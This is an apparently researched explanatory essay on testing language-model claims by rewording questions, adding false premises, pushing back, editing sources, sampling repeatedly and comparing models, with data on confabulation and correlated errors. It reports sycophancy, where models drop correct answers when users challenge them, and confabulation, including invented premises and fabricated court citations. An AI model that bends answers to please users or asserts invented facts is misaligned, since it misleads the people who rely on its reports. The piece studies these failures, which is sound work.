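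Questions with known answers are also likely to be easier, because a fact that is easy to find for a test usually appears often in the training text. When Şenol and colleagues chose recorded facts that few texts mention, the 14 models answered correctly without hedging only 24% of the time.

Benchmarks like AA-Omniscience have the opposite bias. To make version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Fable's 22% of wrong answers therefore probably overstates how often it is wrong on everyday questions, and nobody knows by how much. The removals also make scores from the two versions incomparable. Such revisions are now frequent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observes that within months, models master tests that were meant to challenge them for years.

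Test questions can also leak into the training text. A model that learns an answer this way still gets it right, but its score no longer indicates how it will do on facts outside the test. Artificial Analysis removed all 600 questions it had published with the first version of its benchmark, and published a new set for version 1.1 while keeping the rest private. At launch, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The models had hardly had a chance to train on the new questions, so this shows that the two sets are equally hard, not that the benchmark is immune to leaks. If later models do better on the public questions, leakage will be the likely reason.

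Blanks are easier to replace than ordinary questions, because anyone can invent another chemist to ask about. But the tester has to make sure that nobody has that name, or a correct answer about a real person would count as a confabulation.

Answer keys also contain errors. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. These problems are unusually difficult to check, so answer keys for simple facts should have fewer errors, but Artificial Analysis also had to fix ambiguous and faulty questions when it revised AA-Omniscience.

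A few wrong answers in an answer key matter most when the model being tested is good. If 5% of the key is wrong, and a model that is right 98% of the time never matches the wrong entries, it will score 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, so its measured error rate will be 7% rather than 2%. Under the same conditions, a model with a true error rate of 40% would have a measured rate of 43%, a much smaller relative change. Errors in the key can also raise a score. If the key and the training text both copied a mistake from the same encyclopedia, a model that repeats the mistake is marked correct.

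Known errors in an answer key can help show whether a model saw the answers in training. A model that works out a mathematics problem for itself should get a different answer wherever the key is wrong, so a model that gives the key's wrong answers has probably seen them. This test works best when the errors are unusual, such as a misprinted digit, because a model could make a common mistake without having seen the key.

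## Experiments that change the prompt, the premise or the source

Questions with known answers show how often a model is right, but users often want to check a particular claim for which they have no answer key. They can still change something and see whether the claim changes too, which is Hacking's strategy of intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a biologist injects fluid into a cell and sees the expected change of shape, that supports both the observation and the belief that the microscope is working properly.

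A report that stays the same when it should change is just as informative. In 1903 Prosper-René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, announced a new radiation, N-rays, and claimed that an aluminium prism spread it into a spectrum. The American physicist Robert W. Wood visited his laboratory the next year and could see no spectrum. In the darkened room, Wood removed the prism without anyone noticing and asked Blondlot to repeat the observation. Blondlot reported the same pattern as before, according to APS's *September 1904*, so the prism could not have been producing it. After several similar demonstrations, Wood was convinced that Blondlot was imagining the rays, and on 22 September he wrote to *Nature* to say so.

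Wood's test worked because Blondlot didn't know about the change. Supporters of N-rays also had photographs, and had shifted the screens to guard against accidents. In his letter, which Kook Science's *N ray* reproduces, Wood objected that the experimenter knew about each shift and might unconsciously have held the photographic plate slightly longer on one side. A prompt to a language model can similarly reveal the result the tester expects. For example, "Are you sure?" suggests that the answer was wrong, even when it was right.

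Most changes to a prompt also differ from a biologist's intervention, which alters the specimen. Rewording a question about a chemist's birthday alters only the model's input, which is more like turning the microscope's lens. If a spot turns with the lens, it is a flaw in the lens, but if it stays put, it may belong to the specimen or to another part of the microscope. To alter the specimen, an experimenter would have to change the birthday, wait for people to write about it and train the model again. But if the model is reading a document, the document is the specimen, and anyone can edit it.

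Four changes are within reach of an ordinary user.

| Change | A claim that tracks the facts | A confabulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Stays the same | Changes if it is unstable, stays the same if it is stable |
| Add a false premise | The model corrects the premise | The model builds on the premise |
| Push back | Stays the same, or the model checks it and confirms it | Often changes, but may stay the same |
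| Remove or edit the source | Disappears or changes with the source | Stays the same, or another invention replaces it |

### Rewording the question

In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) put about 1,000 questions from each of two sets to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and marked the answers by hand. They then asked each question again with an unusually small change, starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be".

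On HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually combine two facts, 88% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones stayed the same, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Only 35% of the original answers were right, so about half of the unchanged answers, roughly 300 of 600, were right. Of the answers that changed, only 11% had been right. The tone of the phrase made little difference, though "It must be" separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with 83% of the right answers and 33% of the wrong ones unchanged.

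The program always chose the most likely token, so rewording the question exposed guesses that repeating it would have missed. The model is several generations old, and newer ones may react differently to such phrases.

### Errors that survive thirty rewordings

Kim and colleagues tested wrong answers much more thoroughly. They gave two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQA datasets, without access to outside sources. An AI system wrote 30 rewordings of each question, and the researchers checked that these kept the meaning and contained no hints. They combined each rewording with three instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and five sampling settings, which gave 450 conditions per question.

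They then used their three labels to sort the wrong answers into recoverable errors (semantic illusions, which at least one condition corrects), stable confabulations and expressed uncertainty. Afterwards they repeated the labelling with a fourth instruction, which ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know". With ten rewordings, the wrong answers divided as follows:

| | Recoverable | Stable confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
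|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation to admit doubt | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With the invitation | 64% | 4% | 32% |

About ten rewordings were enough to produce labels that agreed well with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8), and the curves levelled off similarly in three other models. Labels also varied much less than wording. Under one sampling setting, Llama gave identically worded answers 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

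For the typical recoverable error, the right answer appeared in only 17% of rewordings with Gemma and 13% with Llama. If rewordings succeed independently, a user who tries five has a 50 to 61% chance of seeing the right answer at least once. Nothing would mark it as right, wrong answers would probably outnumber it, and taking a majority vote would usually make things worse.

A recoverable error also doesn't prove that the model had learned the fact. Kim and colleagues take a right answer to at least one rewording as a sign that the knowledge is accessible, and they verified that the rewordings didn't make the right answer more likely. That check rules out hints, but the model could still have guessed right by chance. If a question has 20 plausible answers and a model guesses anew each time, ten guesses will include the right one 40% of the time.

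The drop from 36% to 4% also needs careful interpretation, because a single admission of doubt in any condition removes an error from the stable group. A user who adds the instruction to one question may still get a confident wrong answer. The labels cover only questions that the models got wrong at first, so they don't show how many right answers the instruction would turn into "I don't know". Still, the instruction is easy to add, and it brought out doubt about most of the errors that no rewording had corrected.

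Kim and colleagues then used the labels to compare 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions. Seven of the methods detect errors by measuring the model's uncertainty, and on average these missed 50% of the stable confabulations that remained after the invitation to admit doubt. They missed 36% of the recoverable errors and 31% of the answers labelled as expressed uncertainty. The miss rate for stable confabulations varied widely across the seven detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

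The best kind of signal depended on the error:

- Verbal signals, which come from doubt expressed in the answer, were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding stable confabulations, which contain no such doubt.
- Semantic signals, which compare the meanings of several answers, helped most in correcting recoverable errors.
- Internal signals, read from the model's activations, were the best of the three at finding stable confabulations, and they found these more often than recoverable errors.

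Each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to two groups, so adding a few more methods could change the ranking. Still, it makes sense that an error that never shows in the output is easier to find by looking elsewhere.

Detecting an error is also easier than correcting it. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the stable confabulations, while other methods corrected almost none.

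### Adding a false premise

An experimenter can also put a false statement in the question. If a model has written that a chemist studied in Vienna, the experimenter can ask in a new conversation why she left Graz after taking her doctorate there. A model that has learned where she studied should object that it wasn't Graz. If it explains why she left, it made up at least one of the two accounts. This tests a particular claim about a real person, unlike a question about a chemist who never existed.

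Models often accept faulty premises. *RPCBench* (2026) pairs 400 recommendation requests that contain a faulty premise with otherwise identical sound ones. The 11 models tested pointed out the fault in 49.5% of the faulty requests and wrongly reported one in 0.55% of the sound ones. An objection was therefore 90 times as likely when the premise was faulty, which makes it strong evidence of a fault. The lack of an objection is much weaker evidence that a premise is sound, since it only halved the odds of a fault.

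Whether a model objects also depends on whether the premise is useful for answering the question. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added statements to school mathematics problems that didn't support them. In one problem, Jones has 14 items, and the question asks for a total in dollars without giving a price. When the added statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the total couldn't be determined because the problem contained no financial information. When the statement was that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model answered $42 without comment.

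Madiraju tested four small models on 150 problems per condition. These are the results when the statement concerned a person in the problem:

| Model | Objected: useless premise | Objected: usable premise | Answered: useless premise | Answered: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
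| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Some responses objected and then answered anyway, so the figures for one condition can add up to more than 100%. The larger models objected more often, but the gap between useless and usable premises remained in all four.

It is debatable whether $42 is an error. The premise was unsupported rather than false, and nobody had told the models to reject such premises. If a friend says "given that he charges $3", it is normal to go along with it. Madiraju accepts this reading and claims only that models object more reliably to missing information than to unsupported information. But this reading doesn't excuse some responses to an encyclopedia passage about the Normans, where models wrote "The passage states" before the invented premise, although the passage did not state it.

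A model asked to check a draft is therefore more likely to miss a gap that someone has filled with a plausible number than one left open. Asking the model to be vigilant may not help. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, so other wordings could do better.

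### "Are you sure?"

Many users test an answer by questioning it, hoping the model will keep a true claim and withdraw an invented one. But a model may change its answer simply because the user seems unhappy, which researchers call sycophancy. This can happen because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They then replied to every answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run, with "You are wrong!". The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

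| Model | Right answers lost: "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected: "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost: "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected: "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Pushback on Gemini 3 Pro worked roughly as users hope. GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers when asked a mild question but fewer than a quarter when flatly contradicted, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more when contradicted. Newer models have since replaced all four models, and users can't assume the successors react the same way.

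Smaller models can do even worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that under pushback, a Qwen and a Llama model switched from right to wrong answers 42% and 43% of the time, but from wrong to right only 12.5% and 14% of the time. If a model with these rates makes 100 claims, 80 of them true, questioning every claim would make it abandon about 34 true claims and correct about 3 false ones. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged correct answers with plausible arguments for wrong ones, and found that models abandoned the correct answer more often on moral disputes and professional law than on mathematics.

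Some of these changes might have happened without any pushback, just because the model answered a second time. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this by replaying the same conversation with and without the user's objection, about 760,000 times in all, and counting only the difference. The control was necessary because, on the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to about a quarter of the time when the user merely asked again.

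Huang and Zhang also found that a model can be sycophantic under one kind of pushback and much less so under another. On 240 moral questions, they compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only questioned the answer. How strongly a model reacted to one was almost uncorrelated with how strongly it reacted to the other (average correlation −0.01). A fairly confident opposing opinion shifted GPT-5-mini's answers by 38 percentage points, while a hesitant challenge shifted them by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22.

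Moral questions have no answer key, so the researchers turned to arithmetic to see which changes were improvements. The models had to follow two counters through many rounds and decide whether one of them ended above a threshold. Two models behaved in opposite ways:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible numerical work rose from 15% without pushback to between 70% and 91% under most of the polite objections, and 85 to 94% of those replies ended on the correct side. When a user stated the opposite view, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points.
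- Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched sides without recalculating. It gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 percentage points.

So when Sonnet changed its answer, the first answer had probably been wrong, but when Haiku did, the first answer was if anything more likely to have been right. A user who doesn't know how a model behaves can't tell from the change alone whether the first answer was right, but can check any new calculation in the reply.

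However, asking a model for its working before challenging its answer may entrench an error. When the researchers gave Sonnet a full derivation with one corrupted step, the wrong answer survived a challenge much more often than when it was given without a derivation. Sonnet corrected it in 57% of replies to one kind of challenge and 38% of replies to another. It abandoned a correct derivation in only 6% and 4%, so it was still about ten times as likely to change its answer when the derivation was wrong.

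All of this concerns problems that a model can solve again, and it can't recalculate a chemist's birthday. If a user asks "Are you sure?" about the birthday, the model can only draw on the same training, now with a hint that the user has doubts. Pushback is therefore a bad way to test a remembered fact, though it is a reasonable way to prompt a second calculation.

### Removing or editing the source

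When a model answers from a document, a user can remove the passage that is supposed to support the answer, as Wood removed the prism that was supposed to produce Blondlot's spectrum. Suppose a model reports that a contract sets delivery for 12 May. The user deletes the delivery clause from a copy and asks again in a new conversation. If the model still answers 12 May, it didn't need the clause to produce that answer. The date could still be correct, because it may appear elsewhere in the contract, or the model may have seen the contract in training. Wood's test was more conclusive because only the prism could have produced the spectrum.

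Editing the clause is a better test than deleting it. If the edited copy says 19 August and the answer changes to 19 August, the answer depends on the document. A model that invented dates at random would produce the new date about once in 365 times, so if a model that reads the clause reports it 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 360. None of the other changes gives a ratio close to that. The edit should be plausible, unannounced and about something the model couldn't have learned elsewhere. If a document says that Paris is the capital of Spain, the model may answer from its training instead, which is little evidence of how it reads contracts.

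When Şenol and colleagues removed values from documents, the models usually detected that something was missing. Madiraju compared removal with corruption by taking worked solutions to mathematics problems and either removing a number partway through or replacing it with a wrong one. Gemma-4-E2B then had to finish the problem.

| Position of the number | Right final answer when it was missing | Right final answer when it was wrong |
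|---|---|---|
| Early | 42% | 19% |
| Middle | 78% | 23% |
| Late | 98% | 35% |

The model could have caught the wrong number by comparing it with the problem, but it flagged the error only 34% of the time. The experiment covers one small model, but it shows a limit of the editing test, which is that a model whose answers follow every edit will also follow every mistake. If the answer changes to 19 August, the user learns that the model reads the contract but still doesn't know whether the contract is right.

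### A protocol for users

A chemist's birthday doesn't depend on how someone asks about it, so if a model's answer changes with the wording, something other than the birthday influenced it. A changed answer is a good reason for suspicion but not proof of an error, since 12% of the right answers in Joo and colleagues' HotpotQA test also changed. An unchanged answer can raise confidence somewhat, but it can't show that the answer is true, because some confabulations are stable too.

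Passing several of these tests is weaker evidence that a claim is true than it seems, because the tests aren't independent. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, the answers that changed most under pushback were those that had already varied when the model answered the same question repeatedly. An answer that stays the same when the question is repeated is therefore more likely to stay the same under pushback, whether or not it is true.

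For a claim that matters, a user could proceed as follows:

1. Turn the claim into a question that doesn't contain the answer, and ask it in a new conversation. Add "If you are uncertain, say that you don't know."
2. Reword the question three or four times, each time in a new conversation. If the answers differ, treat all of them as unconfirmed, including the most common one.
3. Ask a question that takes a plausible but false version of the claim for granted. If the model builds on it, trust the original claim less. If it objects, look up what it objects to.
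4. For a calculation, ask the model to work it out again from the start in a new conversation, without suggesting that the first result was wrong, and check the steps. Don't use "Are you sure?" to test a remembered fact.
5. For a claim from a document, change the relevant detail in a copy without mentioning it, and see whether the answer follows. Then open the original and read the passage.
6. If the claim has survived all this and a mistake would be costly, look it up in a source with a separate origin.

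## Repeated answers and agreement between models

A user can also keep the same prompt and ask for another answer, from the same model or a different one. Scientists trust a result more when separate observations agree, provided the observations are unlikely to share the same error. Answers from language models often don't meet this condition, so their agreement alone doesn't confirm a claim.

### The argument from coincidence

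Electron microscopes show small dark dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking describes how biologists checked that the electron microscope wasn't creating them. They laid slices of platelets on a grid with lettered squares and photographed them through the electron microscope. Then they stained the slices with a fluorescent dye, looked at the same squares through a fluorescence microscope, and found the dots in the same places.

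Electrons passing through the slice formed one picture, and light from a dye formed the other. Hacking's argument from coincidence is that if the dots were artifacts, two unrelated faults must have produced the same arrangement by luck, whereas if the dots are real, we would expect the match. Suppose each fault scattered five dots at random over 100 distinguishable positions in a square. There are about 75 million such arrangements, so the two pictures would match about once in 75 million tries.

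The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument depends on the instruments having different systematic errors. The argument is also stronger when there are many possible wrong answers. Two models guessing independently will agree about one time in 365 on a birthday, but one time in four on a four-option question.

The encyclopedia also considers the objection that biologists need a theory of light to know that two microscopes are different. It replies that the argument holds anyway, and for microscopes the theory is very good. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so researchers can't assume that models from different companies make different errors. They have to measure how often the errors coincide.

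### Semantic entropy

Asking one model the same question ten times is like looking through the same microscope ten times, so it exposes only errors that vary.

The simplest way to use repetition is self-consistency, which means taking the most common answer and treating its share of the answers as a measure of confidence. Free text makes the counting harder, because "Vienna" and "She studied in Vienna" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented as a hallucination detector in their 2024 paper, counts meanings instead. The method has four steps:

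1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Have a language model compare the answers in pairs, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Vienna" and "Austria" go into different groups, because studying in Vienna implies studying in Austria but not the reverse.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get the probability P of that meaning. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, use the group's share of the answers.
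4. Calculate the entropy over all the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P × ln P

Suppose seven of ten answers give Vienna as the place where a chemist studied, two give Graz and one gives Prague. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. A user would distrust a set of answers whose entropy exceeds some threshold.

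Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and question sets. The method is useful, but it can't distinguish a stable confabulation from a well-known fact, because both have an entropy of 0 when the model gives the same answer all ten times.

### Errors that a model repeats

How much this matters depends on how many errors are stable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied "confident errors", wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They compared five base models, which only continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. On 22,267 factual questions, the assistants made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models.

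The researchers then sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error. Mistral-7B kept giving the same wrong answer for 68.4% of these errors, and Qwen3-8B for 72.3%. The researchers tested whether repetition could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones by comparing 500 confident errors with 500 equally confident right answers from each model. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, hardly better than guessing. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 made many of the repeated errors less consistent, but the AUROC stayed below 0.55, presumably because right answers began to vary too.

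In a separate test on a Llama model, a filter based on repeated answers kept 97.4% of the confident right answers and 93.2% of the confident errors. The likelihood ratio for passing the filter was therefore about 1.05, which would raise confidence that an answer is right from 80% to 80.7%.

These results apply only to answers the models were nearly certain of. Confident errors were 11% of Mistral's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's, and repetition should catch more of the rest. This restriction probably also explains a conflict with the earlier work. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on assistants, yet Farquhar and colleagues got 0.79 with assistants such as LLaMA 2 Chat. Farquhar's test included hesitant answers, which repetition sorts well into right and wrong.

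The preprint's tables also conflict. In one, further training lowers Mistral's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, while in another it raises accuracy on both question sets. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that many confident errors recur when the question is repeated.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern with a different method. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course put assigned questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. Half of the data came from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions. On these questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong (95% interval 40 to 56%).

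The 48% partly reflects how hard the questions are, since GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall. The likelihood ratio, which one can calculate from the published figures, better measures how informative the agreement was.

| Model on GPQA | Right overall | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Right in those cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
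| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |

The largest model agreed with itself most often but was right no more often than mini, so its agreement was the weakest evidence that an answer was right. Ding suggests that training after the first stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, which would fit the results of Huang and colleagues.

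The other half of the data came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In all six comparisons, agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). This fits the argument from coincidence, because AIME allows far more wrong answers, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

Nobody recorded which versions of the models the participants used. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. All the GPT-4.1 models date from 2025 and lack built-in reasoning, so newer models that have it may behave differently.

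Some of the agreement had little to do with the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and mini's on 35%. The models also chose D about 15% of the time, wherever the right answer was. Experimenters should therefore reorder the options each time they repeat a multiple-choice question. If each option appears once in each of the four positions, a model that guesses by letter will pick the same content all four times with a probability of at most 1/64, though a model with a stable misconception would still pass this test.

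### What agreement between two models is worth

A second model might not share the first one's stable errors. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and they give the same answer to one of them. The chance that this answer is right depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question and how often they then pick the same wrong option.

If their errors are independent, both models are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When both are wrong, they pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, or on 1.3% of all questions. The probability that a shared answer is right is therefore

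0.64 / (0.64 + 0.013) ≈ 98%

Now suppose that the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that they then pick the same wrong option 80% of the time. Both models are wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the questions and right on 72%, since each must still be right on 80% overall. They share a wrong answer on 0.12 × 0.8 = 9.6% of the questions. The probability that a shared answer is right falls to

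0.72 / (0.72 + 0.096) ≈ 88%

Agreement still raises confidence from 80% to 88%, but its likelihood ratio drops from 12 to about 1.9. The second model is then about as informative as asking GPT-4.1 mini the same question repeatedly.

| Second model wrong when the first is wrong | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 33% (chance) | 98% |
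| 60% | 33% (chance) | 95% |
| 60% | 60% | 91% |
| 60% | 80% | 88% |

Disagreement between two models keeps most of its value as evidence when their errors are correlated. If the models give different answers, the first is right 46% of the time with independent errors and 43% of the time with the correlated errors of the last row. A user who consults a second model learns more from disagreement than from agreement, but disagreement is rarer when errors are correlated, occurring on 18% of questions rather than 35%.

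### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong option. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong on HELM, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

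Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. This is a problem for users who compare models' answers, since they would naturally pick two good models. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another's answers.

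These figures show that the worked example's 60% rate for picking the same wrong option is realistic, at least on HELM. They don't show how often one model fails when the other does, which the example also depends on.

Models might pick the same wrong option because they favour the same letters. Ding checked this on 46 GPQA questions by comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and picked the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). Their letter preferences alone would have produced about 31% agreement. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but the excess over the expected agreement for Claude Opus 4.7 could have been chance. Letter preferences explain little of the overlap in this small sample, though faulty questions may explain some of it.

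### A vote among fifteen models

Comparing answers from more models may not help much if the models share errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 four-option questions to 15 models without web access. The models' most common answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

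The models' published scores average 75%. If 15 models with that accuracy erred independently, a majority would be right on about 98% of the questions. Shared errors therefore lowered the accuracy of the majority vote by around 14 percentage points.

The majority vote was nearly 10 points better than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. It would be a good choice only for someone who didn't know which model was best.

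They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers but that no vote can recover them. That figure is unimpressive because random guessing would match it. If fifteen programs each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the time.

Unanimous answers were more reliable. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. Even if they had all picked the same wrong option on each of those 5, a unanimous answer would have been right 95% of the time. But the models agreed unanimously on no more than a third of the questions, presumably the easier ones. Some of the questions every model missed were faulty or ambiguous, or needed a document the models hadn't received.

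### Why models fail together

Models may share errors because they lack the same pieces of knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested one consequence of this idea, that models lacking a piece of knowledge should fail all the questions that depend on it, while models that have it should get those questions right.

Ali gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 open models with 0.5 to 22 billion parameters. He looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more often than general skill and question difficulty would explain. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time, so it appeared to know the questions whose correct answer was A.

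To remove the effect of guessing by letter, Ali rotated the options through all four positions and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time. The little of the pattern that remained was on the edge of statistical significance, and it disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

This result need not contradict the other studies, because it answers a different question. Ali's comparison already allows for difficulty, so it treats every model failing the hardest questions as expected. Those shared errors are still enough to weaken agreement as evidence for a user. His data also record only whether an answer was right, so they can't show whether two models picked the same wrong option. The test could also have missed moderate patterns, since in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as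 general skill only about a fifth of the time.

Ali also found that two larger models exposed Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own answers did. He made this comparison after seeing the data, and it covers only one model. The result makes sense, though, because another model may contradict a stable confabulation, which repeating the question to the same model can't reveal.

### Choosing models that differ

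If a second model is only useful when it makes different errors, users need some way to pick one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how well a file compressor could shrink two models' responses together:

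distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two responses, and C(xy) is the compressed size of both joined. If each response compresses to 100 bytes and the joined text to 130, the distance is 0.3, because the compressor could reuse many patterns from one response in the other. If the joined text takes 190 bytes, the distance is 0.9.

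Two responses can also be far apart simply because they use different characters, such as more punctuation. To correct for this, the researchers scrambled the order of the bytes in every response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled distances could predict. The remaining distance reflects how the models arrange their text.

They then compared these distances with shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks, using a score where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average score was 0.167 for the fifth of pairs whose text was arranged most similarly and 0.086 for the fifth arranged least similarly. Differences in meaning did not help predict shared errors, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. After adjusting for accuracy and meaning, the link between arrangement and shared errors had the same direction on all ten benchmarks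 but was clearly different from zero on only four.

This result is promising, but it doesn't yet justify buying a second subscription. Tieman and Markou did not test whether combining the most different models produces better answers. Without the scrambling step, more distant pairs tended to share slightly more errors, so the finding depends on that adjustment. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, so none of the groups came close to being as independent as an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope.

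### Asking until a welcome answer appears

The discussion so far assumes that every answer is counted, but in practice people often keep asking until they get an answer they like and forget the others. A similar problem led particle physicists to lower their limit on the probability that a bump on a graph arose by chance from 0.27% to 0.0064%. For someone who looks in 1,000 independent places, this reduces the chance of finding at least one accidental bump from 93% to about 6%.

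Suppose a lawyer hopes that a precedent supports her client. A model gives a favourable answer 80% of the time if the precedent does support her client and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If she asks once, a favourable answer has a likelihood ratio of 8. But if she asks up to ten times and stops at the first favourable answer, she will almost certainly get one if the precedent supports her client, and will get one 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5.

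The discarded answers would have given her more information. If she gets nine unfavourable answers and then a favourable one, then on these figures the full record is strong evidence against her view. A colleague who sees only the last answer will draw the opposite conclusion.

Waiting for two answers to agree has the same flaw. On a four-option question, two of the first five answers must match, even if the model is guessing. A model that picks birthdays at random will repeat a date within 23 answers more often than not.

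Choosing among many answers is harmless when a conclusive check exists, such as multiplying out the proposed factors of a number. With an imperfect check, each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If a check passes 5% of wrong answers, and a model produces 20 wrong answers that each pass or fail independently, at least one will pass 64% of the time.

The remedy is to decide how many answers to collect before looking at any of them, and to keep them all. Anyone who reports a result should then say how many of the answers gave it, whether seven of ten named Vienna or one of ten did, and how many models and wordings they tried.

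## Audits of citations and sources

When experimenters check a claim by asking the model again or asking a second model, the answers may share an error. A source's contents don't depend on what the model writes, so they can expose such an error. But a model can produce a plausible title and author as easily as a plausible birthday, so a reference alone isn't evidence, and someone has to look up the source and read it.

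A citation can fail in several ways, so it helps to ask four questions about it.

1. Does the source exist? The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of court decisions, describes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that no court had ever made.
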